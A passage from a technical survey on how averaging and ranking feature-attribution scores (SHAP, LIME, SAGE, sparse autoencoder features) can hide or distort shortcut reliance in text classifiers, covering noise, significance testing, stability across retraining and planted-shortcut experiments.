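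Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the scores. They prove that if a feature's average score magnitude is still small, a developer can safely discard that feature. This suits tables better than text, where shuffling would produce strings of unrelated words. An average near zero would still suggest that the feature is safe to discard, but a high one might reflect only how the model handles nonsense.

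### Noise that does not cancel

Averaging magnitudes gives "not" a score of 0.4, as it should. But it also stops random errors from cancelling. If a word has no effect and its scores are Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average magnitude is

$$\mathbb{E}|s|=\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

If a word's attribution scores are only Gaussian noise with mean zero and $\sigma=0.1$, their average magnitude is about 0.08. A word that raises the output by exactly 0.05 every time averages 0.05, so it ranks lower. Collecting more texts doesn't help, because the average magnitude of the noise stays near 0.08. The signed average of the noise does shrink toward zero. Over 400 occurrences its standard error is 0.005, so a steady effect of 0.05 stands out clearly.

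Most real words presumably have both an effect and some noise. Adding the same noise to the steady word raises its average magnitude to 0.09, barely above the 0.08 of pure noise, and a word with no effect but $\sigma=0.12$ would rank above it. Ranking words by average magnitude therefore partly ranks them by how noisy their scores are. This matters most for methods such as LIME, whose scores change from run to run. Retraining the model also changes the scores, and that variation has its own statistics.

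### Rare shortcuts

A cue that strongly changes a few predictions gets a low average of either kind. If a word raises the output by 0.5 in 2% of texts and has no effect in the others, its average is 0.01, even though it strongly affects 200 predictions in a corpus of 10,000 reviews. If the scores in the remaining texts have noise of 0.1 instead of being zero, the average magnitude is 0.088, compared with 0.080 for noise alone.

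If the word is rare, dividing by the number of times it occurs restores the 0.5, but such averages are biased towards rare words. Dividing doesn't help when a common token is a shortcut only in some of its uses. For example, the digit "7" may matter only in "7/10", and its occurrences in dates, prices and running times dilute the score again.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) examines decision trees that predict mortality risk. Many medical tests rank low in a bar chart of average attribution magnitudes. When the paper instead plots one dot per person, long tails appear, because a test that hardly matters for most people can be decisive for a few. The rare extreme scores all point towards higher risk. A shortcut that affects a few hundred reviews could produce a similar tail, which a bar chart of averages would also hide.

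### Scores on different scales

With methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, a score of 0.04 can mean different things in different texts, but averaging treats it the same in all of them. The scores for a text add up to its output minus the output for a baseline, a property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists as completeness. If the baseline output is 0.5, the scores add up to 0.49 for a text with an output of 0.99 and only 0.05 for a text with an output of 0.55. A word that scores 0.04 in both accounts for about 8% of the total in the confident prediction and 80% in the borderline one.

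Explaining probabilities also distorts the scores, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is already near 0 or 1. If a word adds 2 to the log-odds in two texts, it could raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.88 in one and from 0.95 to 0.993 in the other, giving scores of about 0.38 and 0.04. Explaining the raw output, before the model converts it to a probability, avoids this. Sarpong and Commey define attribution that way for classifiers with several classes.

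The choice of baseline also matters. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) explains that a feature with a large effect across the dataset can score near zero on inputs where its value is close to the baseline. With a coefficient of 3 and a baseline of 0, a value of 1 scores 3 and a value of 0.01 scores 0.03. Similarly, if a developer compares each film review with a sample of other reviews that mostly contain high ratings, a high rating could receive a low score because it is close to the baseline, even if the classifier depends on it heavily.

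### Order, position and length

Averaging attribution scores per word also discards each word's context. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, explained how a tagger labels the word "play". It predicted a verb in "I want to play ball" because "play" followed a particle, and a noun in "I went to a play yesterday" because it followed an article. An average score for "play" merges these two rules and omits the preceding word, which determines which rule applies. The word-overlap shortcut in natural language inference is even harder to capture with per-word averages, because it depends on a relation between two sentences that no single word represents.

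Averaging attribution scores by position instead of by word can hide reliance on a feature whose position varies. *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (2023) notes that averaged heatmaps of images are of limited use because the relevant details sit in different places. Text is similar in that a closing rating may be the 80th token of one review and the 310th of the next.

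Reliance on length is even harder to see in averaged scores. If a classifier adds 0.4 to its output for long reviews, and an attribution method spreads that amount evenly over 200 tokens, each token gets 0.002. No word would rise in the ranking, although the model depends heavily on a property that has nothing to do with sentiment.

### Words that act together

A list of single words can't show that some words matter only in combination. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) applied LIME to a simple rule that labels a review positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". LIME gave "not" and "bad" equal positive weights and "good" a higher one. These weights are reasonable for the review being explained. But a ranking of single words would list "bad" as a sign of a positive review, and a developer might well mistake it for a shortcut.

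Shapley values divide the effect of a combination of features equally among its members. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves that SHAP therefore can't distinguish features that work together from features that duplicate each other. For example, suppose one model outputs 1 only if two words are both present, and another outputs 1 if at least one of them is. When both words are present, each gets a score of 0.5 in both models. Yet deleting one word changes the first model's output to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.

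To check whether SHAP scores can be trusted, Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, on the same data. If it matches the black box, interactions matter little and the scores are generally trustworthy. For text, the simplest additive model is a word-counting classifier. The gap between such models and neural networks is usually large in language tasks, so SHAP will often fail this check.

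Scoring pairs of words directly is possible but takes a lot of computation, because a text of 200 words has 19,900 pairs. Even for a table of kidney patients, *Explainable AI for Trees* estimates that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for ordinary SHAP scores and more than three years for pairwise ones. The paper's algorithm is much faster but works only for decision trees.

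### Effect on predictions and effect on accuracy

All these averages measure how far a feature moves predictions, which is a separate matter from whether it improves them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, designed SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) to measure improvement. Let $f_S(X_S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, $Y$ the correct label and $\ell$ the loss, which grows with the error. The value of a set of features is the amount by which it reduces the expected loss:

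$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr]$$

SAGE then applies the Shapley formula to $v_f$. The resulting scores add up to the model's total improvement over always giving its mean prediction.

For example, a cue that raises the predicted probability of a positive label from 0.5 to 0.8 whenever it appears has an average effect on predictions of 0.3, whatever the correct labels are. Under logarithmic loss, this shift lowers the loss by 0.47 if the label is positive and raises it by 0.92 if the label is negative. The cue therefore lowers the average loss by 0.33 per text when 90% of the texts containing it are positive, but raises it by 0.22 when only half are.

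A shortcut can therefore earn a high SAGE score, just as a genuine feature does, on test data that contain the same artefact as the training data. A drop in the score on data where the correlation no longer holds reveals the shortcut. When Covert and colleagues corrupted a table of bank customers by adding one to every month, the month's SAGE value fell well below its value on clean data. *Explainable AI for Trees* found a naturally occurring case by dividing the loss of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take among its features. A feature for atrial fibrillation lowered the loss at first, became less useful as technology and staffing changed, and eventually made predictions worse. Neither example involves text, and the comparison requires labelled data from both settings.

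SAGE can also confuse patterns in the data with what the model uses. In its original definition, the known features help to predict the missing ones, so a feature can get credit just for correlating with something the model uses. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises SAGE for this, and adds that most features get some importance, which makes the list unmanageable. Covert and colleagues themselves usually fill in missing features independently of the known ones. A feature that the model ignores then gets exactly zero, which is what a developer looking for spurious reliance needs, but the model is run on combinations of features that may never occur in real data.

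### Sparse autoencoder features

Some of the losses above arise because every word counts as a separate feature. A classifier may treat "8/10", "eight out of ten" and "four stars" alike, while a word ranking splits them into fragments. Sparse autoencoders provide units that may fit the model better. At each token, a layer of a language model produces a long vector of activations $z$. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild this vector from a few directions out of a very large set:

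$$z\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is a learned direction and $a_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most $i$ at any one token. Each direction is a sparse autoencoder feature. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active, and many features respond to something recognisable. If one feature responded to high ratings in any wording and at any position, its average score would combine evidence that is separated when scores are averaged by word.

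Attribution scores for such features are still noisy, and positive and negative scores can cancel when averaged. The texts that activate a feature show only what its activity correlates with. To find out what the feature does, researchers have to change it and observe the model's output.

### A test against interventions

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attribution scores with the results of such interventions. They used GPT-2 Small, a generative model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at its seventh layer. The texts were single sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 sentiment dataset. Since GPT-2 isn't a sentiment classifier, they trained two small classifiers, or probes, to predict sentiment from the features active at a sentence's last token. The linear probe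 was right on 76.1% of validation sentences, and the other probe, a small neural network that used only 116 frequently active features, on 73.5%.

They applied SHAP, integrated gradients and a variant of gradient × input to the probes. For ground truth, they intervened in GPT-2 itself by setting a feature to zero or increasing its strength, then measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. They tested how well each attribution method ranked features by the size of their effect (importance) and by their signed effect (direction), using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

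Over all 116 features, averaged SHAP scores correlated modestly with importance, at 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one. For direction, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. When Xie and Al-Moubayed drew ten random sets of 20 features, none of the results was significant after correction for the number of tests. The attribution methods correlated much more strongly with each other than with the interventions, at 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural probe. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is faithful.

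To see what averaging cost, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared averaged SHAP scores with each sentence's own scores on 100 sentences. At first the sentence's own scores looked far better on importance, 0.41 against −0.27 for the linear probe. Much of that gap was an artefact of the comparison. Features with high averages are often inactive in a given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. The fairer comparison uses only active features:

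| Probe and criterion | Sentence's own scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, importance | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear, direction | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural, importance | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Neural, direction | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Averaged scores were no worse than a sentence's own scores on importance, and were clearly better for the neural probe. They were worse than a random order on direction, where the sentence's own scores beat them in about nine sentences out of ten. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

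The way they averaged probably accounts for much of this. For the linear probe, their formula gives feature $j$ the averaged score

$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar a_j-\mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar a_j$ is the feature's mean strength over 2,000 test sentences and $\mu_j$ is its mean over 100 baseline sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so $\bar a_j$ and $\mu_j$ differ only by chance, and the sign of the difference is close to a coin toss. With a weight of 2 and means of 0.30 and 0.28, the score is +0.04. A slightly different baseline sample with a mean of 0.32 would turn it into −0.04. The signs cancel almost by construction. The size of the score holds up better, because features with large weights and variable activity tend to produce larger differences.

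Two further results fit this reading. The probe's weights, whose signs don't depend on the baseline sample, had a correlation of 0.41 with direction across the 116 features. The significance tests compare sentences while holding the averaged scores fixed, so they don't account for chance variation in which 100 baseline sentences were drawn. The study is good evidence against averaging signed SHAP scores over data that resemble the baseline. It is less informative about averages within a predicted class, and it didn't test the more common average of magnitudes.

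Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with an expected effect. They appended a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences, or deleted the only sentiment word from others, with 100 pairs of each kind. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions. They then used AUROC to measure how well attribution scores ranked the changed features above randomly chosen others. AUROC is the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. For insertions, it was 0.792 with both a sentence's own SHAP scores and averaged ones. For deletions, it was 0.520 with the sentence's own scores and 0.509 with averaged ones.

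Their explanation is that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another reason may be that a deleted word's features are mostly inactive afterwards, which leaves little to attribute. A developer who relied on such scores could fail to notice that a model treats the absence of something, such as a rating, as evidence.

These results come from one small model, one layer and one task, and the largest models today have thousands of times as many parameters. Also, the scores explain the probes, while the interventions act on GPT-2, so some of the disagreement may arise because a probe uses features that GPT-2 doesn't use when it predicts "wonderful" or "awful".

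### Remedies and their cost

The cheapest remedy is to report more than one number per word. *RHALE* (2023), a method for plotting the effects of features, calls the problem aggregation bias and shows the standard deviation of individual effects beside their average. In its opening example the true average is 0 and the standard deviation is 5, so a plot of averages alone would suggest that the feature does nothing. Four invented words show how the statistics complement one another:

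| Scores of the word | Average | Average magnitude | Standard deviation | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 in half its uses, −0.4 in the rest | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Noise only | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Always 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 in 2% of uses, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

Only the 99th percentile ranks the rare shortcut first, but a developer needs many occurrences of a word to estimate it, since 2% of 50 uses is a single use. Ranking words by their highest score instead is sensitive to noise, because the largest of 10,000 noise scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 is typically almost 0.4. Plotting every score for each word avoids the choice of statistic, but nobody can inspect 20,000 plots, so developers still need some summary to choose which words to look at.

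Another remedy is to average within groups of similar texts. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* for a DistilGPT2 model that detects chatbots posing as customers. They grouped stretches of text by dialogue act (what the speaker is doing, such as telling a hotel which area they prefer) and ranked words separately for each act. In text stating travel needs, phrases like "any options?" pointed to a chatbot and "my wife" to a human. A single ranking for the whole corpus was less specific to what the customer was saying.

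On two datasets, removing the top words in the grouped rankings lowered the model's output more, as measured by AOPC, than removing the top words in a single ranking. This held for both classes and both ranking formulas, one adapted from Mor and colleagues. Some of the advantage is probably mechanical, because a list made for the relevant dialogue act contains more words that occur in the text, so there are more to remove. The result shows that grouped lists are more relevant to individual predictions, but not that they reveal more shortcuts.

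Grouping takes time and needs more data. Identifying the dialogue acts took 0.84 seconds per utterance with a purpose-built model and 3.48 seconds with a large language model, which was about three quarters of the system's total running time. With the large language model, 10,000 utterances would take almost ten hours. Averages are also noisier in smaller groups, because a word with 100 occurrences has only five in each of 20 equal groups. The groups must also separate the uses that differ. Grouping by the next word would separate "not good" from "not bad", but grouping by dialogue act would not.

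If nobody knows in advance which groups matter, clustering inputs by their scores can define them. Amoukou and Brunel measure how much worse each prediction becomes without a given feature, cluster inputs with similar results, and average within each cluster. Their method requires training a new model for every feature, which is feasible for a table with 20 columns but not for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. *Explainable AI for Trees* instead clusters people by their SHAP scores and finds groups with similar mortality risk for similar reasons. This needs no retraining, but any noise or cancellation in the individual scores carries over into the clusters.

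## How stable and how significant a ranking is

A developer who repeats the whole analysis will get a somewhat different ranking, for three reasons. A different sample of texts gives different average scores. Methods such as LIME make random choices, so their scores change from run to run. Retraining the model with a different random seed produces a different model, perhaps equally accurate, which may rely on different words. Collecting more texts reduces the sampling error and usually the noise from the attribution method, but not the differences between trained models.

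### Standard errors and resampling

Suppose that a word occurs in $n$ texts, and let $m_t$ be its mean score in text $t$. If the texts are independent, the average of these means has the standard error

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $m_t$. With 400 texts and $s=0.1$, the standard error is 0.005, and a 95% confidence interval reaches about 0.01 either side of the average. The spread between texts already includes any random error that the attribution method makes separately in each text. It misses errors that all texts share, such as the error from one unlucky baseline sample used for every SHAP score.

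The $n$ in this formula is the number of texts, because occurrences of a word within a text are not independent. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from the fiction in the British National Corpus. The name "Matilda" occurs 577 times, and male authors use it almost three times as often per million words as female authors. A chi-squared test, which treats every word as an independent draw, gives a p-value below 0.0001 for this difference. But the name appears in only 5 of the 409 texts, and one text contains 408 of the occurrences. Tests that treat each text as one unit find no significant difference, with p-values of 0.44 for a t-test and 0.78 for a resampling test.

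Attribution scores have the same problem, since the occurrences of a word in one review share an author, a topic and a prediction. If a word occurs $k$ times in every text, and its scores within a text have correlation $r$, the variance of its average score is $1+(k-1)r$ times what it would be if the occurrences were independent. With eight occurrences per text and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4.5. A developer who treated each occurrence as an independent sample would report a standard error less than half the correct size.

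Most words occur more often in some texts than in others, and the bootstrap accounts for this without a special formula by resampling whole texts. The developer draws $N$ texts at random, with replacement, from a corpus of $N$ and recomputes every word's average, repeating this 1,000 times. The standard deviation of a word's 1,000 averages estimates its standard error, and their 5th and 95th percentiles bound the middle 90%. Recording the ranks as well can show, for instance, that a word ranked 10th could plausibly be anywhere from 4th to 60th.

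*Bootstrapping dispersion measures* (2025), a post for corpus linguists, says that, as a general rule, resampling should use the same units that the corpus compilers sampled, such as texts or speakers. So if a few prolific reviewers wrote much of a corpus, the developer should resample reviewers. Resampling is unreliable for a word that occurs in only two or three texts, because every resample reuses the same few scores.

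### Testing thousands of words at once

If a vocabulary has 30,000 words and none of them affects the model, testing each at the 5% level yields about 1,500 words that falsely appear significant. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by 30,000 and accepts only p-values below 0.0000017. This threshold makes even one false finding unlikely but misses many real effects.

A developer who will check the words afterwards can tolerate a few false findings among many real ones. The usual tool for this is a procedure that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, at or below a chosen level $q$:

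1. Compute a p-value for each of the $m$ words.
2. Sort the p-values from the smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to the largest, $p_{(m)}$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)}\le kq/m$.
4. Report the $k$ words with the smallest p-values.

Suppose five of ten words have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.019 and 0.030, the other five have p-values above 0.1, and $q$ is 5%. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The fourth p-value is the largest within its limit, so the developer reports the first four words, including the second, even though its p-value is above its limit. Bonferroni would have kept one word, and uncorrected testing would have kept five.

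The limits follow from how many small p-values chance would produce. Among 30,000 words without any effect, about 15 would have p-values below 0.0005. If 300 words have p-values that low, roughly 15 of them, or 5%, are false positives. The guarantee holds for independent p-values and for some forms of positive dependence. It may fail for words because the SHAP scores in a text sum to a fixed total, which can make them negatively dependent. A stricter version of the procedure works under any dependence, but for 30,000 words it divides every limit by about 11.

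With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. A word with that p-value passes at $q=5\%$ only if at least 600 of the 30,000 words have p-values that low. The developer therefore needs far more resamples, a t-test on the text means, or a shorter list of candidates.

A significance test also needs a null hypothesis. For signed scores, the natural one is an average of zero. Average magnitudes are positive even for pure noise, so they need another baseline, such as the averages after shuffling the scores among the tokens of each text. Given enough texts, though, nearly every word will differ significantly from any baseline. Lijffijt and colleagues discuss this objection, which the linguist Adam Kilgarriff raised for word frequencies, arguing that the null hypothesis is never true. They also discuss Stefan Gries's reply that analysts should look at effect sizes and confidence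 intervals. The reply works for attribution too, if the developer uses the test to remove noise and then ranks the remaining words by effect size. "Terrible" will pass any such test, and should, because the test doesn't measure whether a word is a genuine feature.

Held-out texts provide a simpler check. The developer splits the corpus at random, picks the top 50 words using one half, and tests only those 50 on the other. The Bonferroni correction then requires a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.0000017. The second half also gives fairer estimates of effect sizes, because words reach the top of a ranking partly by luck. If 30,000 words have no effect and each average has a standard error of 0.005, the highest average will typically be about 0.02, but the same word's average in the other half will be close to zero. However, halving the data raises standard errors by about 40%. This check also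 can't expose an artefact of the corpus, which both halves contain, or a peculiarity of the one model that scored the texts.

### Verifying the order of a ranking

A word can have an effect clearly above zero and still hold its rank by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, therefore test whether the top feature truly scores higher than every feature below it. The winner of a noisy contest tends to be a lucky one, so they compute the p-value conditional on that feature having come first. If the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the test at the 5% level reduces to

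$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}>1.96$$

where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two highest scores and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard errors. Scores of 0.050 and 0.045 with standard errors of 0.002 give 1.77, so the developer can't be confident of the order. If the first rank passes, the procedure compares the second feature with everything below it, and so on until a test fails. With at least 95% probability, all the ranks verified in this way are correct. A variant tests whether the top $K$ features are the right set, whatever their order.

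An older approach compares all pairs of features and corrects for the number of comparisons, which would be about 450 million for 30,000 words. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid that correction because a feature passes only if it beats every feature it is compared with. They tested their method on neural networks trained on five tables with 12 to 30 columns, estimating Shapley values 50 times for each of 30 records per table. The share of runs with a wrongly verified rank never exceeded the chosen significance level, but the method could often verify little. On a table of German credit applicants, the 5% test could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the records.

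Those experiments concern the noise in scores for individual records. The same mathematics applies to averages over a corpus, but it assumes that the errors of different features are independent. This assumption fails for words from the same texts, and none of the experiments tested the method on a vocabulary.

### A table instead of a list

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the ranked list with a table that also reports direction and uncertainty. The method selects the features with the highest average SHAP magnitudes and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's own output from them. Each row of the table gives a feature's SHAP importance and rank, its regression coefficient, and the coefficient's standard error, confidence interval and p-value. The standard errors are computed with the HC3 formula, which allows the variance of the regression's errors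 to differ between data points.

Fidelity and bootstrap stability also help a reader judge the whole table. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces. Bootstrap stability measures how little the coefficients change when the developer resamples the records. The reader needs both because a regression can fit well and still divide the effect arbitrarily between two correlated features.

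The coefficients can differ sharply from the importance scores. For example, if the output depends on the square of a feature that is symmetric around zero, the feature has a large SHAP magnitude but a coefficient of zero. Kim and colleagues found much milder versions of this in random forests trained on seven tables. For a bike-rental table, 36% of the selected features had confidence intervals that included zero, and fidelity was only 0.40. Every feature had a clear direction for a power-plant table, where fidelity was 0.98.

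In a table for a sentiment classifier, "not" would probably have high importance but an unclear coefficient, a useful sign that its effect depends on the words around it. But Kim and colleagues tested only tables of numerical data. Their p-values also don't account for using the same records to select the features and test them, so a developer with 30,000 candidate words would still need a correction or held-out texts.

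### Training the model again

All the uncertainty so far concerns one trained model. If a developer trains $M$ models and averages a word's score over them and over $n$ texts, the variance of the result is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{text}}^2}{n}$$

With one model, $\sigma_{\text{model}}=0.01$ and $\sigma_{\text{text}}=0.1$, going from 400 texts to 40,000 lowers the standard error only from 0.011 to 0.010. Almost all of the remaining error comes from variation between models, which resampling the texts doesn't measure. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) recommends resampling random seeds and test examples together to capture both sources of error. The method was designed for comparing model performance, but it works just as well for a word's average score.

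Studies disagree about how much retraining a text classifier changes its attributions. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) finds different attribution rankings for models that make the same predictions and differ only in their random starting parameters. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that random initialisation has only a limited effect on BERT's scores, and that the effect is larger in long sentences.

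The task may account for some of this disagreement. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 models per task from RoBERTa or its French relative CamemBERT, changing only the seed. They kept models of similar accuracy and texts that all of these models labelled the same way. They scored the words with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and involves no randomness. They measured stability by correlating each model's scores for a text with the average scores of the other models.

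When one class always contained the name "John" and the other "James", the correlation was almost perfect. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. On real texts, stability differed significantly between classifying abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics and classifying French press articles as news or opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary of the abstracts separates the classes more clearly. If so, an obvious shortcut should persist through retraining better than a subtle one. All these correlations were measured within single texts, and averages over a corpus may be more stable.

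### The collinearity theorem

Retraining causes the most trouble for a ranking when features carry the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once, though users commonly want all three. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution score for $j$ is higher. It is stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure can produce. It is complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties.

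The proof's one premise is that the procedure can produce a model $f$ that gives $j$ the higher score and a model $f'$ that gives $k$ the higher score. A complete ranking must put either $j$ or $k$ on top. If it puts $j$ on top and is stable, it also does so for $f'$, so it isn't faithful to $f'$. If it puts $k$ on top, the same argument shows that it isn't faithful to $f$. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer.

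Collinearity, or strong correlation between features, comes in only as a reason to believe the premise. If two features are interchangeable in the data, and the training procedure treats them alike, half of the trained models will favour each. Correlation alone doesn't have this effect. In a table of breast tumour measurements, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order between tree models 48% of the time. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped only 2% of the time, because one of the two mattered more. The theorem applies to both pairs, since it requires only that the order can change. How often it changes depends on the average gap $\Delta$ between the two scores and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that gap across models:

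$$\text{flip rate}\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rate is 50% for a gap of zero and 16% for a gap of one standard deviation.

Caraker and colleagues look for unstable pairs by training $M$ models and computing $Z=\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma$ from the estimates. They take a value above 1.96 to mean that retraining will rarely change the order. But with 25 models, a $Z$ of 1.96 means that $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.39, which gives a flip rate of 35% by their own formula. A high $Z$ therefore shows that the average order is clear, but single models may still often reverse it.

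On the same tumour data, retraining changed the ranking much more than noise in the attribution method did. Repeating a sampling-based version of SHAP on one fixed neural network made 47 of 435 pairs unstable, meaning they swapped order more than 10% of the time. Comparing 20 retrained networks made 380 pairs unstable. That figure is probably inflated, because the retrained models also had different test records. For tree models, using the same test records throughout reduced the unstable pairs from 162 to 102.

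Caraker and colleagues then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 tree models on each. In 52 of them (68%), at least one correlated pair was unstable. The share was 35% for tables with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones, partly because larger tables have more pairs and a single unstable pair is enough for a table to count. They call 68% a lower bound because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true rate is just above the threshold. The test can also wrongly flag a pair as unstable. This has a 7.5% chance of happening to a pair with a true rate of 5%, so a table with a hundred such pairs would almost certainly be counted. The survey shows that instability somewhere in a ranking is common, but not that most of a typical ranking is unreliable.

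### Averaging over models and its price

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues recommend, called DASH, is to train many models, compute average SHAP magnitudes for each, and average again over the models. In one experiment on artificial data, 25 models brought the flip rate within correlated groups below 1%. Real data can be harder. For the most unstable pair of tumour measurements, the flip rate was 45% with one model and still 30% with averages of 25. It was zero with 50, but only 50 models existed, so every average of 50 was probably the same one. To bring the flip rate down to 5%, their formula requires

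$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

which is about 120 models for this pair.

If two features are interchangeable, no number of models will separate them, and the developer has to report a tie. Ties make the ranking more stable but less complete. A tie among five interchangeable features discards the order a single model would have given, which is one of 120 possible orders, but retraining would have changed that order anyway. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting a total score for the group, which is more stable than the scores of its members.

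Ties do little harm when a developer is looking for shortcuts, because the order of two tied words hardly matters. The greater danger is that correlated words can split the attribution for one shortcut and all fall below the cutoff. Adding up their scores and ranking them as a group prevents this.

### What carries over to words

The ranking tests, the φ-table, the survey and the averaging results all come from tables with numerical columns. The theorem also applies to words whenever two equally good models order them differently. The coin-flip result may not hold for BERT, because it assumes that training treats the two features alike. Pretraining has already given BERT different representations of "hand" and "sanitiser", so one word may rank above the other nearly every time.

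In one of two small text experiments, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree models on newsgroup posts, using word counts weighted by rarity. The top word changed between models in 60% of the posts. Yet across the corpus, only two pairs of words swapped order in more than 10% of cases, and the pair that swapped most often, "eternal" and "hell", did so in 19%. Most words correlate weakly with each other, so a corpus ranking can be fairly stable even when explanations of single texts are not.

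The other experiment used DistilBERT and ranked the tokens of ten sentences by the attention they received. Across five fine-tuning runs, 14.5% of the pairs of neighbouring tokens were unstable, including the pair "not" and "bad". With only five models, a pair counts as unstable if one or two runs order it differently from the rest. Adding random noise to the attention weights raised the figure to 88%, but the noise was much larger than the changes from fine-tuning. Attention weights are also a different kind of score from SHAP values, and Caraker and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

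Rankings are presumably least stable for words that nearly always occur together, such as the parts of a name, a fixed phrase or a rating like "7/10". One model may put most of the weight on "7" and another on "10", although both rely on the rating. Scoring the phrase as one unit removes this arbitrary choice. Scores for larger units also seem more stable. *More Than Words* compared two BERT models that differed only in their initialisation, and the top quarter of sentences in a film review was the same for both in 53% of cases. The paper also found that sentence scores were more stable than token scores in 8 of 12 comparisons across a range of settings.

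### An unstable ranking can still be right

A ranking can change with every retraining and still describe each model correctly, because the instability comes from the training procedure. Suppose the deployed classifier relies on "hand" and a retrained version relies on "sanitiser". A ranking with "hand" on top is correct for the deployed classifier, and replacing "hand" in its inputs would confirm this. Averaging scores over models could hide the deployed model's reliance on a word. If the deployed model gives a word a score of 0.5 and the other 24 models give it zero, the average is 0.02.

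A stable ranking can still be wrong. A formula that always favours common words will rank "the" near the top after every retraining, and a method that gave every word the same score would be stable but useless. Standard errors and significance tests have the same limitation, because they measure how precisely the developer knows the average score, not whether it is faithful.

Which ranking to use depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs scores from that model, with intervals computed by resampling the texts. A developer who wants to clean a training set, or who retrains every month, needs to know which words models trained this way tend to rely on. Scores averaged over several such models are better for that purpose.

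## Experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

To test whether attribution scores are faithful, researchers need to know what the model depends on. They can arrange this by inserting an artificial cue into some training texts, labeling those texts according to the cue, and training a classifier on the mixture. They then verify that the classifier's predictions follow the cue on new texts, since a low score would be correct for a cue the classifier doesn't use. After that, they check whether an attribution method ranks the cue highly.

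### Nonsense tokens in text classifiers

Bastings and colleagues worked out this design for text. They added nonsense tokens to the model's vocabulary, so no original text could contain a counterexample, and planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one token marks class 0 and another marks class 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
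- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

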